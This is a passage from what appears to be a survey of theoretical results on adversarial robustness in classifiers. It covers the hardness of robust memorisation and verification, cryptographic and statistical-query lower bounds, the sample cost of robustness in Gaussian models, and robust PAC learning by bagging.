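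The dataset has $n$ dimensions and contains:

- points at $n$ and $-n$ on every axis, with label 1;
- points at $2n$ and $-2n$ on every axis, with label 2;
- one point for each clause, with label 1, whose coordinates are $n/4$ for each variable in the clause, $-n/4$ for each negated variable and 0 elsewhere.

The robustness radius is $\tfrac12-\gamma$ for a tiny $\gamma$. To turn a solution into a network, let $v_i$ be $+1$ if variable $i$ is true and $-1$ if it is false, and set

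$$F(x)=[v\cdot x-1.5n]_+ +[-v\cdot x-1.5n]_+ +1.5-\gamma .$$

The classifier returns 1 or 2, whichever is closer to $F(x)$. The label is therefore 1 when $v\cdot x$ is between $-1.5n$ and $1.5n$, and 2 when it is clearly outside that range. By moving every coordinate, an attacker can change $v\cdot x$ by almost $n/2$. With six variables, the limit is 9 and the attacker can change $v\cdot x$ by almost 3:

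| Training point | Distance of $v\cdot x$ from 0 | Under attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axis point at 6 | 6 | stays below 9 | label 1, correct |
| Axis point at 12 | 12 | stays above 9 | label 2, correct |
| Clause with one to five true terms | at most 6 | stays below 9 | label 1, correct |
| Clause with six true or six false terms | 9 | can reach almost 12 | label 2, wrong |

So the network robustly memorises the data exactly when $v$ solves the puzzle. The longer part of the proof shows that if any other two-unit network robustly memorises the data, the signs of one hidden unit's weights give a solution. An efficient method for fitting these networks would therefore solve the puzzles efficiently.

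The difficulty in these datasets comes entirely from the attack. Without an attack, $F$ memorises the data for every choice of $v$, because no clause point goes past $1.5n$ and the points with label 2 are at $2n$. The radius is also far below its limit, since the closest points with different labels are $n$ apart and the robustness ratio is therefore only about $1/n$.

Plain memorisation with small networks is hard on other datasets. Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃R-Complete*, prove this for networks with two inputs, one hidden layer and two outputs. Deciding whether such a network can fit a dataset exactly is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. That is probably harder than any problem in NP. Deciding whether an exact fit exists stays hard even when every dataset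 that has one also has a smooth one, with a small Lipschitz constant. Yu and colleagues point out that the hardness of plain memorisation does not imply the hardness of robust memorisation, or the reverse. When a two-unit network can memorise a dataset, a robust fit may or may not exist.

Both kinds of hardness disappear when the network is allowed to grow. One hidden unit per training example is enough for plain memorisation, and Yu and colleagues show how to construct a robustly memorising network with about $12Nd$ non-zero parameters in polynomial time. The complexity of robust memorisation is unknown for networks between two hidden units and that size, a range that includes the usual CIFAR-10 networks, which have tens of millions of parameters. Dong and colleagues reached almost perfect robust training accuracy on CIFAR-10, which suggests that robustly fitting its true labels at the usual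 radius is not one of the hard cases.

### Checking a finished network

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, compare three questions about a ReLU network and a single input:

| Question | Logical form | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Can an attacker change the label within the radius? | Some change works | NP-complete |
| Is the network robust at this input? | Every change fails | coNP-complete |
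| Do any allowed weights make the network robust at this input? | For some weights, every change fails | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |

"Complete" means that a problem is among the hardest in its class. The class coNP is the counterpart of NP in which "no" answers are easy to check. Problems that are $\Sigma_2^P$-complete are probably harder still, because they would stay hard even for a computer that could solve any NP problem in one step. Marro and Lombardi suggest that this extra difficulty is one reason researchers so often break new defences with small adjustments to known attacks.

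The last row of the table is weaker evidence about training than it seems. If all the weights of an ordinary network can be chosen freely, robustness at one input is trivial, because a network whose weights are all zero gives every input the same label. Marro and Lombardi's problem is hard because it restricts which weights are allowed, and their proof uses weights that encode the variables of a logical formula.

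The hardness of checking a network's robustness is better established. A ReLU network divides its input space into pieces and is linear on each of them, so a simple method is to examine every piece. One hidden layer with 100 units can create 5,051 pieces in two dimensions and about $2\times10^{13}$ in ten. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) show in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that no method can do much better in the worst case. Under a standard assumption somewhat stronger than the belief that NP-hard problems have no efficient algorithms, the running time must grow at least as fast as the number of hidden units raised to a power proportional to the input dimension. If the depth can grow, the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single number as input. Calculating a network's Lipschitz constant is also NP-hard, even with one hidden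 layer, so it can be hard to tell whether a given network is smooth.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that the hardness does not depend on exact coincidences between a network's weights, because it survives a little random noise. The proof uses logical formulas with three terms per clause and represents each clause with four ReLU units. Three of the units contribute $\tfrac13$ each if their term is true, and the fourth subtracts the excess when more than one term is true, so a clause adds $\tfrac13$ to the output if it is true and 0 if it is false. It is NP-hard to distinguish formulas whose $m$ clauses can all be true together from formulas in which at most nine tenths can. In the first case the network's largest output is $m/3$, and in the second it is at most $3m/10$. This difference grows with the number of clauses, and random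 noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 on every weight almost never hides it.

The theorem leaves open whether typical trained networks are hard to check. For small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Marro and Lombardi compared the exact distance from an input to the nearest change of label with the best result from seven standard attacks. The best result overestimated the distance by only 2% to 5% on average. Networks in practical use are far larger, and their exact distances are generally unavailable.

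The difficulty of checking robustness also affects training, because the inner maximum in adversarial training is the attack problem from the table's first row. Solving it exactly at every step would be intractable in the worst case. But a robust classifier can be easy to build even though arbitrary networks are hard to check. For example, Yu and colleagues' smooth network has a known Lipschitz constant by construction, so its robustness around the training examples can be verified without a search.

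### A difference between classes hidden in Gaussian noise

Bubeck and colleagues' 2018 paper on computational constraints gave the first evidence that computation could be the obstacle to robustness on new inputs. They work in the *statistical query model*, where a learner chooses a function of the input with values between 0 and 1, and receives the function's average over each class, with an error of up to $\tau$. The learner never sees individual examples. Gradient methods largely fit this model, because a gradient is an average over examples. With $T$ queries, a learner gets no more information than it could get from about $T/\tau^2$ examples.

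Their task relies on two distributions that look alike in their averages but almost never produce the same values. Here is a small case:

| Distribution | Values | Probabilities | Mean | Variance | Third moment | Fourth moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $-1,\ 1$ | $\tfrac12,\ \tfrac12$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | $-\sqrt3,\ 0,\ \sqrt3$ | $\tfrac16,\ \tfrac23,\ \tfrac16$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Standard Gaussian | all real numbers | bell curve | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

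The first three moments are the same in all three distributions, yet every value of A is at least 0.73 away from every value of B. Longer lists of values match more moments. To match $m$ moments, Bubeck and colleagues take the values from the roots of two consecutive Hermite polynomials, and the gap between the two lists shrinks only like $1/\sqrt m$. They then blur both distributions slightly to make them smooth.

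To build inputs with $d$ coordinates, they choose $k$ perpendicular directions at random and keep them secret. Along each of these directions, one class follows A and the other follows B. In every other direction, both classes are Gaussian. Anyone who knows the secret directions can classify an input by measuring it along them. An attacker would have to move most of the $k$ measurements across a gap, which takes a change of about $\sqrt{k/m}$ in $\ell_2$. With 100 secret directions and the small example above, the two classes are at least 7.3 apart before blurring.

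A learner that queries averages without knowing the secret directions gets almost the same answers as it would for a pure Gaussian, unless a query happens to line up with those directions. There are exponentially many possible sets of directions, nearly perpendicular to one another, and each query can test only a tiny fraction of them. If only three moments matched, a learner could find the directions from the fourth moments, so the number of matched moments has to grow with $d$.

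So far, even ordinary classification is hard. Bubeck and colleagues make it easy by adding one coordinate, which is 0 for one class and a small number $t$ for the other. A linear classifier can read the label from it, but an attacker with a radius above $t$ can erase the difference. The resulting task has these properties:

- An efficient algorithm can learn a linear classifier that is right on unaltered inputs.
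- A classifier exists that is robust at a constant radius, which can be as large as desired, while typical inputs have a norm of about $\sqrt d$. A moderate number of examples is enough to identify it if computing time is unlimited.
- To learn a classifier that is robust at any radius above $t$ on 99% of new inputs, a learner needs at least $2^{d^c}$ statistical queries for some constant $c>0$, even if the errors in the answers are almost exponentially small.

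The lower bound does not cover methods that use individual examples, such as the nearest-neighbour rule. Bubeck and colleagues expect that rule to fail because a new input's distances to examples of one class have almost the same distribution as its distances to examples of the other. In 2018, the only known problems that had exponential lower bounds for statistical queries but could be solved efficiently by other means involved linear equations over finite fields.

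### Tasks built from cryptography

Lower bounds for all efficient learners require a computational assumption, usually a cryptographic one. As *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) explains, NP-hardness concerns the worst instance, whereas a learner only has to do well on most examples from a distribution. Cryptography is useful here because it supplies problems that are hard on average.

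A pseudorandom generator is an efficient function that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer one that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a truly random string. In their cryptographic follow-up, Bubeck and colleagues use random strings of $n$ bits as one class and the outputs of a generator with an $n/2$-bit seed as the other. Only $2^{n/2}$ of the $2^n$ possible strings are outputs, so a random string is usually far from all of them. With $n=1{,}000$, at most one in two billion random strings is within 100 bit changes of an output. A classifier that compared its input with every generator output would therefore be robust, but no efficient classifier does better than guessing.

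A generator with a secret key gives a task that has an efficient robust classifier but is hard to learn. The Blum–Blum–Shub generator, whose key is a pair of large primes, repeatedly takes square roots modulo their product and outputs one bit of each result. Anyone who knows the primes can tell its outputs from random strings, but no efficient learner can do so without them, under a standard assumption about numbers whose factors are unknown. Again, an extra coordinate that reveals the label makes the task easy when there is no attack.

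Degwekar and colleagues noticed a weakness in this example. The classifier can use the key to identify an exact output, but not one with flipped bits, so it has to try every possible correction. In a 1,000-bit string, there are about 166 million ways to flip three bits and $2.6\times10^{23}$ ways to flip ten. The efficient classifier can therefore tolerate only a fixed number of flips, however long the string is.

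Error-correcting codes solve this problem. They store a message with enough redundancy to recover it after some bits have changed. For example, a code that repeats every bit five times survives two flips in each group of five. Degwekar and colleagues combine an efficient code, Enc, with a pseudorandom function $F_K$, which turns a string $x$ into one bit that looks random to anyone without the key $K$. The two classes are

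$$\big(0,\ \mathrm{Enc}(x,\,F_K(x))\big)\quad\text{and}\quad\big(1,\ \mathrm{Enc}(x,\,1-F_K(x))\big).$$

Without an attack, the first bit gives the label. If an attacker erases it, a learner must predict $F_K(x)$, which no efficient learner can do better than chance. A classifier with the key corrects the flipped bits, computes $F_K(x)$ and compares it with the bit in the message to recover the label. It tolerates changes to an eighth of the bits. The construction needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, and almost all of cryptography depends on their existence. If $F_K$ is replaced with a function that is hard to compute on average, a robust classifier still exists, but no efficient one does.

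One objection to these examples is that they attach the answer to a task no efficient learner can solve, so the easy clue has nothing to do with the hard problem. Degwekar and colleagues also give a task without an attached answer. One class consists of the codewords of a random linear code, which are sums of a few fixed random strings, and the other consists of the same codewords with every bit flipped. On unaltered examples, a learner can use linear algebra to recover the code and generate new examples of both classes. After an attacker flips a small random set of bits, linear algebra fails, and classification becomes as hard as a well-known problem called learning parity with noise. A classifier with secret information about the code can still correct a limited number of flips. For strings of 10,000 bits, their formulas give a limit of 10 flips for this efficient classifier and 1,000 for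 one with unlimited time.

### When limited computation requires larger models

A learner with limited computing time may also need a larger model. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2022) prove this for artificial tasks in *Overparameterization from Computational Constraints*, assuming that one-way functions exist. They measure model size in bits.

In the simplest version, a secret string $P$ determines every label. The label of an input $x$ is 0 if $x$ and $P$ both have a 1 in an even number of positions, and 1 otherwise. If $P$ is 1011 and $x$ is 1101, they share a 1 in the first and last positions, so the label is 0. When $P$ consists of $\alpha$ random bits, a model much smaller than $\alpha$ bits cannot store enough of $P$ to predict labels better than guessing. An efficient learner can find $P$ by solving linear equations and then store all of it.

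Now let a pseudorandom generator produce $P$ from a seed of $\lambda$ bits. A learner with unlimited time can search for the seed and store only the seed. Suppose an efficient learner could also produce an accurate model much smaller than $\alpha$ bits. No such model exists for a truly random $P$, so anyone could break the generator by running the learner on examples labelled with a string and checking whether it produced a small, accurate model. An efficient learner must therefore use about $\alpha$ bits for a rule that $\lambda$ bits describe completely.

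For the robust version, each input contains $x$ twice, once openly and once in an error-correcting code with a second secret string $Q$ added to it. The attacker can overwrite the open copy. To recover $x$ from the other copy, the classifier has to subtract $Q$, which has $\beta$ bits and comes from the same short seed. By the same reasoning, an efficient robust learner needs about $\beta$ bits. Garg and colleagues can choose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as any two increasing powers of $\lambda$ above the first. With $\alpha=\lambda^2$, $\beta=\lambda^3$ and $\lambda=1{,}000$, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the sizes are:

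| Learner | Goal | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited time | robust on new inputs | about 2,000 |
| Efficient | accurate on unaltered new inputs | about 1 million |
| Efficient | robust on new inputs | about 1 billion |

The inputs themselves can be short, because each one can use a small selection of the positions in $P$ and $Q$.

When larger networks are more robust in experiments, this may be because no efficient training method can find the robust classifiers that small networks can represent. Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness, by contrast, applies even to a learner with unlimited computing time.

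Limits on the attacker's computation can help the defender. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which each input carries a digital signature and the classifier rejects any input whose signature does not match. An efficient attacker cannot forge these signatures, although one with unlimited time could. The paper also proves that if an efficient algorithm can generate a task's data, and efficient attackers on that task are much weaker than unlimited ones, then the task must contain NP problems that are hard on average. Photographs carry no such signatures, and PGD finds adversarial examples for ordinary image networks in a few steps, so limits on computation give those networks little protection.

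### Whether photographs resemble these tasks

All known results on the hardness of robust learning on new inputs come from tasks designed to be hard. Nobody has shown that tasks involving photographs or any other natural data are hard in the same way. Bubeck and colleagues called this the most important open question for their thesis, and a difficult one, because natural images have no agreed mathematical description.

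In the tasks based on codes, different codewords are far apart, so a learner can robustly memorise its training set by storing it, but it will still do no better than guessing on new inputs under attack. Adversarially trained image networks show a similar but milder pattern.

But the designed tasks differ substantially from image classification. In the designed tasks, efficient learners do no better than guessing under attack, whereas Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network still classified most new images correctly under PGD. If there is a computational barrier for photographs, it affects only part of the task, such as images whose reliable features are especially hard to learn. In the task with random linear codes, random flips are also enough to defeat every efficient learner, whereas the networks that Szegedy and colleagues tested withstood random noise.

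Human vision is evidence that an efficient robust classifier for photographs exists, but we can infer little from it about how hard such a classifier is to learn. People do not learn to see from 50,000 labelled pictures, and evolution had partly shaped their visual system before they were born.

Degwekar and colleagues offer a more general argument against a computational barrier. They suppose that a task has a robust classifier, that no efficient learner can find one, and that a single efficient attack defeats all efficient learners. When this attack is applied to examples of both classes, the robust classifier can still tell the two attacked sets apart, so their distributions are very different, yet no efficient algorithm can distinguish them. By a known theorem, any such pair of distributions gives a one-way function, as long as an efficient algorithm can generate the examples. With some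 further conditions, the task would even give a weak form of public-key encryption. They would find it very surprising if classifying photographs were a source of cryptography, so they lean towards the view that efficient methods for natural tasks exist but nobody has found them yet.

This is only a weak reason for optimism. The argument requires one attack that works against every efficient learner, while real attacks such as PGD use the gradients of the particular network they target. A task could be hard for all efficient learners without having a universal attack, and the argument would not apply to it.

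Recent positive results also show that robustness need not add to the running time of learning. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025) studies inputs drawn from a Gaussian or similar distribution, with labels that a linear classifier may not fit perfectly. The goal is accuracy within $\varepsilon$ of the best linear classifier's. The best earlier algorithm achieved this with a polynomial classifier, but small changes to the input could change its label at a large share of inputs. The new algorithm takes about the same time, roughly $d^{1/\varepsilon^2}$, and also guarantees that the share of inputs within distance $r$ of a point the classifier labels differently is at most proportional to $r$.

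That running time is polynomial in $d$ only when $\varepsilon$ is fixed. With CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the formula gives about $10^{349}$ steps, and the number was already this large without robustness. Yet simple methods learn useful linear classifiers from real data in seconds, so worst-case running times can greatly overestimate how long ordinary learning takes. They may overestimate the time for robust learning just as much.

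*Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) extends efficient robust learning beyond linear classifiers. Its algorithm competes with the most accurate classifier in a broad class whose members have few inputs near their decision boundaries, whether "near" means a small distance or a large one. The share of inputs near the learned boundary exceeds the bound for that class by at most a constant factor. However, efficient learning has limits even for linear classifiers. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Smoothed Agnostic Learning* (2026) studies a related problem in which the learner competes with linear classifiers whose inputs receive a little random noise. Its lower bounds suggest that no fully polynomial algorithm can reach the best possible error.

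## How many training examples robustness requires

Even a learner with unlimited computing time may have too few examples to tell a robust classifier from a fragile one. The results below concern robustness on new inputs, because a shortage of data cannot prevent a network from robustly memorising the examples it has.

### Two Gaussian classes

The main theoretical case for the data explanation comes from *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). In its model, the positive class is centred at a hidden vector $\theta$, whose $d$ coordinates have typical size 1, and the negative class is centred at $-\theta$. Each input is the centre of its class plus independent Gaussian noise in every coordinate. The noise has a large standard deviation $\sigma$, of order $d^{1/4}$, so no single coordinate reveals much about the label.

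To estimate $\theta$, a learner can multiply each training input by its label ($+1$ or $-1$) and take the average, $w$. It then classifies a new input $x$ by the sign of the score $w\cdot x$. Suppose that $d=3{,}072$, as for CIFAR-10, that every coordinate of $\theta$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and that $\sigma=4.8$. For an $\ell_\infty$ attack of radius 0.5, a direct calculation gives roughly these accuracies on new inputs:

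| Training examples | Accuracy without an attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1% |
| 5 | over 99.99% | 60% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 96% |
| 14 | over 99.99% | 99% |

A robust classifier exists, since one built from the exact value of $\theta$ would have a robust accuracy above 99.99%. A single training example is enough for ordinary accuracy, but the resulting classifier fails on almost every attacked input.

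The reason is that errors in $w$ mostly cancel without an attack and add up under one. With $N$ examples, each coordinate of $w$ contains noise of about $\sigma/\sqrt N$. On an unaltered input, the noise in different coordinates pushes the score in different directions. An attacker can instead shift every coordinate of $x$ by $\mu$ in whichever direction lowers the score, which lowers it by $\mu$ times the sum of the absolute values in $w$. When noise dominates $w$, that sum is about $d\sigma/\sqrt N$. The score on a typical input is about $d$, so it survives only if

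$$\mu\,\frac{d\sigma}{\sqrt N}<d,\qquad\text{or}\qquad N>\mu^2\sigma^2 .$$

Schmidt and colleagues prove that when $\sigma$ is of order $d^{1/4}$, averaging on the order of $\mu^2\sqrt d$ examples is enough for radii up to ¼. They also prove that no learner can succeed with fewer than about $\mu^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, whatever kind of classifier it uses. For $d=3{,}072$, $\sqrt d$ is about 55 and $\sqrt d/\ln d$ is about 7, but the bounds also include unknown constant factors.

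The lower bound assumes that each coordinate of $\theta$ is drawn from a standard Gaussian. Given the training data, a new positive input then follows a Gaussian with some centre $c$, and a new negative input follows the same Gaussian centred at $-c$. If no coordinate of $c$ is larger than $\mu$ in absolute value, an attacker can subtract $c$ from every positive input and add it to every negative one. The two distributions then coincide, so every classifier is right half the time on average. The attacker makes the same change to every input of a class and does not need to know the classifier. When $N$ is small, $c$ is close to zero, with coordinates of about $\sqrt{N/(\sigma^2+N)}$ in size.

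The theorem is better at describing how the required number of examples grows with $d$ than at predicting that number for realistic $d$. With $d=3{,}072$, $\sigma=4.8$ and a radius of 0.75, its lower bound on robust error is 24% after one example but close to zero after two.

Robustly memorising the training examples is easy here, and the nearest-neighbour rule is enough to do it. Two examples from different classes typically differ by about 26 in some coordinate, so the robustness ratio at radius 0.5 is only about 0.04.

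### Data where the extra cost shrinks

Robustness requires the extra examples here because the noise is large. If $\sigma$ were 1 instead of 4.8, one example would satisfy $N>\mu^2\sigma^2$ at any radius below 1. Schmidt and colleagues point out that real images may contain much less noise of this kind. A learner with prior knowledge of $\theta$ could also need fewer examples, and image networks have some prior knowledge built into their convolutional layers.

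The number of examples that robustness requires also depends on the type of classifier. Another source from the same paper is like Nakkiran's example, except that the learner must first find out which coordinates tend to match the label and which tend to match its opposite. Rounding again undoes the attack, so one example is enough for ordinary accuracy and for robust accuracy at any radius below 1. A learner restricted to linear classifiers again needs about $\sqrt d$ examples, up to a logarithm, even at the small radii that linear classifiers can withstand. Ordinary accuracy is equally easy to reach on this source and the Gaussian one, so the number of examples it requires does not determine how many more robustness requires.

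MNIST images are nearly black and white, so thresholding their pixels should help. When Schmidt and colleagues replaced a network's first layer with fixed thresholding units, the network needed far fewer MNIST images to reach a given robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, thresholding made no significant difference.

They also trained networks on subsets of different sizes. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, accuracy on unaltered test images stopped improving with far fewer training images than accuracy under PGD did. This fits the Gaussian model, but it shows only how much data adversarial training needs, and another method might need less. Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), in *It Is All About Data*, reviewed 77 papers on data and robustness and concluded that robust models need more examples, especially in high dimensions. They warn that most of the formal results rely on simple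 artificial data models such as the Gaussian one.

### Eliminating candidates one by one

In the paper that listed four explanations for adversarial examples, Bubeck and colleagues argued against a shortage of data. Suppose a learner has a list of $M$ candidate classifiers, and one of them makes no robust errors on the source. The learner picks any candidate that is robustly right on all $N$ training examples. A candidate with a robust error above $\varepsilon$ passes each example with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, so it passes all of them with probability below $e^{-\varepsilon N}$. The chance that any bad candidate passes is therefore below $Me^{-\varepsilon N}$, which is at most ⅓ when

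$$N\ \ge\ \frac{\ln M+\ln 3}{\varepsilon}.$$

The bound depends only on the logarithm of $M$, so a learner can search a very large list with a moderate number of examples. Bubeck and colleagues also prove a version in which the best candidate can make some robust errors.

In the Gaussian task with coordinates of $\pm1$, there are $2^{3072}$ possible vectors $\theta$, each with one candidate classifier. The natural logarithm of that number is 2,129, so a robust error of 1% requires at most about 213,000 examples. This bound is very loose, since averaging reaches the same error with 14 examples, but it grows only in proportion to $d$. However, the learner would have to check about $10^{925}$ candidates. Bubeck and colleagues concluded that computation was a more likely obstacle than data.

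Most realistic lists of possible sources are infinite. Bubeck and colleagues replace such a list with a finite one, chosen so that every possible source is close to one on it. Two sources count as close if one turns into the other when a small share of the inputs moves anywhere and the rest move slightly. The slight movement reduces the robustness radius a little. If each class comes approximately from a generator network with $m$ weights and $\ell$ layers, the logarithm of the finite list's length is about $m\ell$ times a logarithmic factor.

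For photographs, the bound could still be large. A generator with a million weights and ten layers gives a bound of at least 10 million examples, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. This bound may also be loose, but it does not show that existing datasets are large enough. The two papers are also compatible for the Gaussian source, since Schmidt and colleagues prove that robustness can take about $\sqrt d$ times as many examples, and Bubeck and colleagues prove that the number is never exponential in $d$. A factor of 55 may still matter a great deal to someone with a fixed dataset.

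### Why one robust fit can fail

The standard theory of learning, PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, fixes a class of classifiers and counts the examples that are enough for every source, without assuming a finite list of candidates. If some classifier in the class is always right, about $v/\varepsilon$ examples are enough to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ without an attack, where $v$ is the VC dimension of the class. With at most a logarithmic factor more examples, the learner can pick any classifier in the class that fits them.

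Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that the same recipe can fail under attack even when $v=1$. Their example uses $3m$ inputs, all with a positive label, whose balls do not overlap. Each classifier labels every point positive except for $m$ weak spots, one in each of $m$ different balls. There is one classifier for each choice of $m$ balls, and no two classifiers share a weak spot. The VC dimension is 1, because labelling two points in all four ways would require one classifier that is negative at both points and another that is negative only at the first, and those two would share a weak spot.

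Now suppose the source draws its inputs evenly from $2m$ of the $3m$ balls, chosen at random. One classifier has all its weak spots in the other $m$ balls, so it is perfectly robust on this source. A learner with $m$ examples has seen at most half of the source's inputs, and it must choose a classifier with $m$ weak spots. Even if it avoids every ball it has seen, at least half of the remaining balls belong to the source. On average, at least $m/2$ weak spots fall in the source's $2m$ balls, so the robust error averages at least ¼. By combining such classes for every $m$, Montasser and colleagues obtain a single class of VC dimension 1 for which no number of examples is enough.

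This failure affects *proper* learners, which must output a classifier from the class. An improper learner can instead take a majority vote of any three classifiers in the class. No two share a weak spot, so at most one votes negative at any point and the majority is positive everywhere.

Montasser and colleagues also proved that some improper learner succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension and every shape of ball. Their bound on the number of examples is about $v\,v^*/\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors, where $v^*$ is the *dual VC dimension*. This swaps the roles of inputs and classifiers, so $v^*$ is the largest number of classifiers whose outputs can take every possible combination as the input varies. For linear classifiers, $v^*$ is proportional to $v$, but in general it can be as large as $2^{v+1}-1$, or 2,047 when $v=10$. From 2019 until 2026, therefore, no one had ruled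 out that robustness could multiply the number of examples needed by a factor exponential in $v$.

### A vote over random subsets

Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved that robustness costs at most a constant factor. If some classifier in the class is perfectly robust on the source, a learner reaches a robust error of $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ from about

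$$\frac{v+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

examples, which is the best possible rate without an attack. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, had independently published the same rate slightly earlier. Hanneke and Shaeiri also treat sources on which every classifier in the class makes some robust errors. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best one, a learner needs about $(v+\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ examples, again the ordinary rate.

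Their method, *binomial bagging*, works as follows when a perfectly robust classifier exists:

1. Flip a coin for each training example and keep the examples that land heads.
2. Pick a classifier from the class that is robustly right on all the examples kept.
3. Do this for every possible outcome of the coins, which means all $2^N$ subsets, and label new inputs by majority vote.

An attacker can target the weak spot of a single classifier, but to defeat a majority vote they must find one altered input that fools half of the classifiers at once.

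The proof removes one training example, takes the vote from the remaining $N-1$, and checks whether the vote is robustly right on the removed example. Repeat this for every example, and let $q$ be the number of failures. For each failed example $i$, fix an altered input $z_i$ in its ball that the vote gets wrong. The number of failures cannot exceed $60v$, for the following reasons:

1. At least half of the subsets without example $i$ give a classifier that is wrong at $z_i$. Half of all subsets omit $i$, so at least a quarter of all subsets give a classifier that is wrong there.
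2. The classifier from a random subset is therefore wrong, on average, at a quarter or more of the $q$ altered inputs. This is possible only if at least one subset in 16 gives a classifier that is wrong at $q/5$ or more of them.
3. For each subset, write down which altered inputs its classifier gets wrong. By a standard result called Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension $v$ can produce at most $(eq/v)^v$ different patterns when $q>v$. Some single pattern with at least $q/5$ errors must therefore come from a share of at least $1/\big(16(eq/v)^v\big)$ of all subsets.
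4. If a subset contains example $i$, its classifier is right throughout the ball around that example, including at $z_i$. Every subset that produces the pattern must therefore omit all the examples where the pattern has an error. The coins omit $q/5$ or more specified examples with probability at most $2^{-q/5}$.

Together, the last two steps give

$$2^{q/5}\ \le\ 16\left(\frac{eq}{v}\right)^{v}.$$

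The left side eventually grows much faster than the right. For $v=1$ and $q=60$, the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,610, so there cannot be 60 failures.

Because a new example from the source is in the same position as a removed one, the expected robust error after training on $N$ examples is at most $60v/(N+1)$, or 1.2% for $v=10$ and 50,000 examples. This bound doesn't depend on the size or shape of the balls. To get a guarantee that holds with high probability, Hanneke and Shaeiri combine the votes from many initial portions of the training data. When no classifier in the class is perfectly robust, they use held-out examples to choose a cut-off that replaces the simple majority.

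### Fewer examples, more computation

The exact vote requires $2^N$ robust fits, one for each subset of the training examples, but voting over a random selection of subsets gives nearly the same result. Montasser draws random samples with replacement and needs only about $v^*$ robust fits, which can run in parallel. The 2019 method needed about $N^v$ fits, which is about $10^{47}$ for $v=10$ and $N=50{,}000$ examples.

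In general, a learner needs at least $v^*$ robust fits. Montasser constructs classes with $v^*=2^{v+1}-1$ for which any learner that makes fewer has a robust error above 20% with probability at least ⅓, regardless of how many examples it has. There are always two altered inputs with opposite correct labels that none of its classifiers can distinguish. Without an attack, a majority vote of three fits achieves the optimal rate. The factor $v^*$ thus applies to the amount of computation instead of the number of examples.

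The count also treats each robust fit as a single step, although robust fitting is NP-hard even for networks with two hidden units. *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning* (Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner, 2024) shows that for some classes no computer program can always find the classifier with the fewest robust errors on a training set, even though a program can count the errors of any given classifier. For digital images and networks of a fixed size and precision, an exhaustive search can always find this classifier, given enough time.

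### Easy sources can still cost more

The theorems from 2026 are consistent with the result for two Gaussian classes. Linear classifiers without an offset have VC dimension 3,072 in 3,072 dimensions, so in the worst case, an error of 1% requires about 307,000 examples, ignoring constants, with or without an attack. The Gaussian source is far easier, requiring one example for ordinary accuracy and about 14 for robust accuracy. Robustness can therefore multiply the number of examples needed on an easy source while the worst-case number stays the same up to a constant.

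Photographs seem to be an easy source in this sense. A class of networks that can fit any two-class labels on 50,000 images has a VC dimension of at least 50,000. The bound $60v/(N+1)$ is then far above 1 and guarantees nothing, with or without an attack. Networks trained on that many images are accurate on new ones anyway, so the worst-case rate is a poor guide to their accuracy. A shortage of data could therefore still explain why networks trained on photographs aren't robust. If robustness on CIFAR-10 required $\sqrt d$ times as many examples, as in the Gaussian model, and 50,000 images were enough for ordinary accuracy, robust accuracy would take about 2.8 million. Nobody has shown that photographs follow that model, but the gains from training on extra and synthetic images are consistent with a shortage of data.

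Relying on a single robust fit could explain another part of the shortfall. Adversarial training approximates such a fit, and it is the kind of learner that fails in the example with weak spots. With digital images, enough examples would eventually end the failure, because each ball contains a finite number of images. At a radius of 8 brightness steps, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, giving up to $17^{3072}$ altered copies. Montasser cites a bound by Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour in which the number of examples for a single robust fit grows with the logarithm of this number, here about 8,700. Montasser and colleagues had shown that proper learners sometimes cannot avoid such a logarithmic factor. In the worst case, then, a vote might need thousands of times fewer examples than a single fit.

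In one of Schmidt and colleagues' experiments, a network fitted the CIFAR-10 training set almost perfectly under PGD attack, but its robust test accuracy was only 47%, against about 87% on unaltered test images. Either a shortage of data or the limits of relying on a single trained network would produce this pattern. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest testing whether combining adversarially trained networks by vote does better, which would be useful because any improvement would come without new data.

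### When the true label can change inside the ball

All of these results count an answer as wrong if it differs from the label of the original input. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, call this "constant in the ball" and prefer a definition they call "exact in the ball", in which the classifier has to agree with the true label of the altered input. If $c$ is the true rule and $h$ the classifier, the attacker succeeds when some $x'$ in the ball around $x$ satisfies

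$$h(x')\ne c(x)\quad\text{(constant)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad h(x')\ne c(x')\quad\text{(exact)}.$$

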